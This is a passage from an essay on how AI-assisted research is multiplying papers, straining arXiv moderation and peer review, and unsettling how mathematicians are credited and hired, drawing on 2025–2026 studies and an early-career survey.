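| AI makes everyone ten times as fast | 0.1 years | 0.4 years | 8 to 29 papers |
| AI does nearly all the work | 0.1 years | 0.1 years | None |

Papers that take little effort are less of a problem for hiring than papers that take every candidate the same effort. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, the committee can still tell the candidates apart by asking for eight papers, although someone then has to read them all. If AI does nearly all the work, no requirement helps, because either both groups will meet it or neither will.

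A hiring committee can use papers to judge ability as long as weaker candidates find the work harder. It doesn't need to believe that hard work makes a paper better, which is the mistake behind the effort heuristic. But if the fastest candidates are the ones who can pay for the best AI, the committee will end up selecting candidates by how much money they have.

### Polished writing and weak papers

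Writing was among the first parts of a paper to take less effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted to three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its wording with the originals, and looked for wording typical of the model in later abstracts. They treated an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed these signs, and compared the author's output before and after that paper with the output of similar researchers whose papers showed none.

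Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (which includes mathematics, physics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The gains were largest for people who probably found writing in English hardest. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% to 89.3% more papers, depending on the server, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% more for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to native language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI mainly saved people time on writing.

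Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicated good research. They used the Flesch formula, which scores how easy a text is to read:

206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. One possible reason is that the most complex AI-assisted papers were those in which the model did most of the writing.

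Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown AI caused the extra papers. Someone is more likely to post a first AI-assisted paper during a productive period, which would make adoption look more effective than it was. The extra papers may still have had value, since adopters also cited more books and slightly more recent work. But a reader could no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. The researchers fear that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university instead, which would undo some of the benefit of AI for people who write in a second language.

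*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined vocabulary, the range of topics within disciplines and the structure of papers, and found that language models had only a limited effect on research as a whole so far. This is compatible with a large increase in the number of papers, because scientists can write many more papers without changing what the papers are about.

### Twice as many papers in two years

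The number of papers has kept rising since Kusumegi and colleagues' data ended. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its statement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions more than doubled over the first eight years, then almost doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

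arXiv's moderators are volunteers, who used to restrain the few people submitting far more than anyone could reasonably write. AI has made it unclear what a reasonable number is. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, and it counts rejected papers towards the total. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

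Avasthi (2026), who writes about scientific publishing, objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much research enters the scientific record. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two real results a month. But without a limit on submissions, a few people could take up most of the moderators' time.

The limit did not stop submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the growth, though one month is too little evidence to tell. The limit can't prevent growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

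Journals have a larger task than arXiv, because their reviewers are supposed to judge whether a paper is right. If researchers share the work equally, then

reviews each person owes = papers per person × reviews per paper / authors per paper

If a researcher co-writes two papers a year, each with three authors and three reviews, her share of the reviewing is two reviews a year. If AI raises her output to three papers, her share rises to three reviews. If teams also shrink to two authors, it rises to four and a half.

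Reviewers can also let more unsound papers through without getting worse at their job. Suppose they accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. If 100 of each are submitted, they accept 80 sound and 20 unsound, so a fifth of the published papers are unsound. If unsound submissions rise to 400 and nothing else changes, they accept 80 of those, and half of the published papers are unsound.

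People who only read papers also have trouble keeping up. A summer research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, finds problems for its undergraduates by looking through every new arXiv paper in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) say the programme may soon have to stop doing this, and suggest that an AI assistant could do the first sorting.

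### Ideas are quicker to produce than to test

Google DeepMind argues in its July 2026 policy paper that AI agents have made ideas abundant while tests remain slow and expensive. The company makes such agents and would benefit if governments followed its advice to pay for scientists to use them. But the paper also points out what the agents can't do, and its examples support the argument.

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent. Within two days it produced five possible explanations and ranked the right one first. Having the idea at the start could have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do experiments to find out which of the five was correct.

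In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. It took laboratory tests on human liver cells to find out that two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show who generally chooses better, and a drug that works in cells may still fail in patients.

How much this bottleneck slows a field depends on how the field checks ideas. Formal proofs can be checked without experiments, and programs are easy to test if there is a clear way to score them. In materials science, an agent can search through possible catalysts, but a chemist has to make and measure the promising ones. Robots can do some of this work, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of automated laboratories. But robots are expensive, suit only some fields,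 and can't make cells grow faster.

Mathematicians have a different problem, which is that AI produces proofs faster than they can absorb them. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong calls this "proof indigestion". One young mathematician described a project that stalled for several weeks because of a closely related AI-generated paper. Its main theorem was impossible to make out, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it. Lean could have checked the proof, but the mathematician needed to understand it.

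### An economy of theorems

Mathematicians have long rewarded proofs more than explanations. Bessis doubts that hard theorems were ever a reliable sign of good mathematics. He distinguishes "official math", the axioms, theorems and proofs, from "secret math", the intuition people use to find and understand them. By his account, only official math earns credit, definitions earn none, and exposition counts against a mathematician. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called explaining other people's work a job for "second-rate minds".

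Credit for being first can also hinder understanding. Bessis says he never wrote down a proof of his best theorem. He announced it at the bottom of a slide at his last invited talk, hoping someone would develop it. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. Explaining it would have been useful, but another mathematician would have got little credit for doing so.

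If AI produces most of the theorems, this system of credit will have little human work left to measure. Bessis's essay is subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it" because the part of mathematics that employers count would lose its value, while the human part would remain valuable.

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI did, rather than try to measure each author's contribution. Baker agrees, but points out that hiring and prize committees would still have to work out what the author contributed. These committees have treated publication in a prestigious journal as a sign of a good paper, and a good paper as a sign of a good mathematician. If journals ignore AI's share, publication can still be a sign that the paper is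 good, but no longer that its author is a good mathematician.

### What young mathematicians expect

People without permanent jobs have the most to lose from this change. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students (about 85%) and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that only 9% had become more likely to stay.

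Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of the survey's respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to tenure, while 6.9% expected it to become easier. 76.5% would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Yet many respondents used AI. Among those who described their use, 85% searched the literature with it, 54% used it to prove specific results and 13% had used it to generate complete proofs.

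These percentages may not apply to young mathematicians in general. Brandenberger and colleagues, who are at MIT, call their survey an informal temperature check. They asked people they knew at other universities to pass it on, and it also spread through group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't answer, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 69.9% amounts to about 186 people. If 1,000 people had seen the survey, we would know only that at least about 19% of them had become less likely to stay.

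The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, soon after OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, so strong feelings at the time may have affected the answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry audience at Berkeley two days after the announcement, when the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told students that their profession might not exist when they graduated. But almost everyone answered the survey before OpenAI released more than 700 further results on 6 October, so opinions may since have become gloomier. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay also may not actually leave.

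The written answers are more informative about credit, although they come from the same volunteers. One person asked how future committees would "know that I'm smart" if AI could replicate the papers, whereas senior mathematicians had proved their ability before AI could do that. Another feared that employers would expect dozens of papers that their authors didn't fully understand, a more extreme form of the eight-paper requirement. A third expected a struggle between people who could and couldn't afford the most powerful models. Of the 181 who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% spent their own money.

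Some respondents had become more secretive. A visiting student heard a group discuss an unsolved problem and later sent its leader an AI-generated proof, although the group had chosen to work mostly without AI. Other respondents had stopped sharing unfinished work or listing open questions in their papers. When credit goes to whoever finishes first, and finishing takes an afternoon, a mathematician who mentions a good question risks losing the credit for solving it. Faster proofs could therefore reduce the exchange of ideas if the rules of credit stay the same.

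Others were hopeful. One respondent was relieved that publishing new results would count for less, and expected people to value teaching and explanation more.

Established mathematicians have begun to discuss what to do. In late October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford organised a meeting at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. It filled a lecture hall and drew more than 750 people online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that Green opened the meeting by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". Several respondents to the survey were already impatient with general statements from professors with secure jobs, and wanted departments, journals and funders to announce what they would reward.

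### Judging people in conversation

In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) make some of the most detailed proposals. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which status depends on priority and publication records. Committees would instead look for deep understanding, judgement, vision and the ability to communicate. Committees would not treat papers alone as decisive evidence of these qualities, and would rely more on talks, discussions, mentoring and collaborative work.

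Graduate students would also face more oral examinations. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) explains how these could work. A student may prepare with any help she likes, including AI, but must answer questions in person. After she states a definition, the examiner asks what would go wrong without one of its conditions. After she gives a proof, he asks for its main idea and a possible generalisation. He might also give her a faulty argument to repair.

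Papers used to be evidence of understanding because they took much more effort to write without it, and such questions restore that difference. Someone who understands a proof can answer in a minute, while someone who has only had AI write it may need months of study first. A candidate who uses AI to learn the material well enough to answer does understand it, which is what the examiner wanted to know.

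Etingof and Gerovitch would let students use AI. They propose research laboratories where people think through problems together, use AI with care and check its output. They also see a role for mathematicians in interpreting AI's results and in repairing and formalising the existing literature. They would respect colleagues who choose not to use AI.

*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly expects universities to hire people who add to human understanding and communicate it well, even if AI created the mathematics. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes a very different proposal from Max Weinreich, who wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. This would make papers hard to produce again, but only if committees could tell which ones were AI-free. One survey respondent already suspected colleagues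 of hiding how much they used AI. It is also unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that AI had proved.

### Who gets into the room

Judging people by interaction may favour those already well connected. A student at MIT can talk to many leading mathematicians every week, while an equally able student at a small university may meet one a year. Outsiders could get around this by proving a theorem. Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire when he proved a celebrated result about the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, and experts recognised its importance without having to know him.

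Funding agencies face the same difficulty. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, now that AI can help anyone write a persuasive proposal. Google DeepMind thinks such responses are promising but may favour experienced experts and cost more. People who have gained most from AI's help with written English could also lose that advantage in an interview.

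Examiners have used oral examinations to exclude people deliberately. *Jewish Problems* (Khovanova and Radul, 2011) collects questions that the mathematics department of Moscow State University once gave to Jewish applicants and others it did not want. The problems had simple solutions that were extremely hard to find. An applicant who failed could not easily complain, because the examiners could show how short the answer was. Giving every candidate comparable questions and keeping a record of the answers would make this method of exclusion much harder, though examiners could still favor candidates who talked like them.

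Interviews also take more time than written work. If 300 people apply for a job, having three mathematicians spend an hour with each would take 900 hours of staff time. The department will more likely interview ten people, and it has to choose them by their papers, their recommendations or the reputation of their universities. Papers are losing their value as evidence, and recommendations and reputation favour the well connected even more than interviews do. The department could instead ask all applicants to record a short explanation of a result, but they could read out an AI-written script.

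Money may be a more basic obstacle. One survey respondent doubted that anyone would pay for mathematicians to explain AI's proofs on a large scale, and suspected that tenured professors liked the idea because it gave them something to do. Another pointed out that an administrator might compare a postdoctoral researcher with AI tokens costing a twentieth as much. Etingof and Gerovitch reply that society has long paid for pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge, and that some posts are funded by endowments that universities generally can't spend on anything else. Those endowments protect some existing jobs but don't create the new ones that most people in the survey would need.
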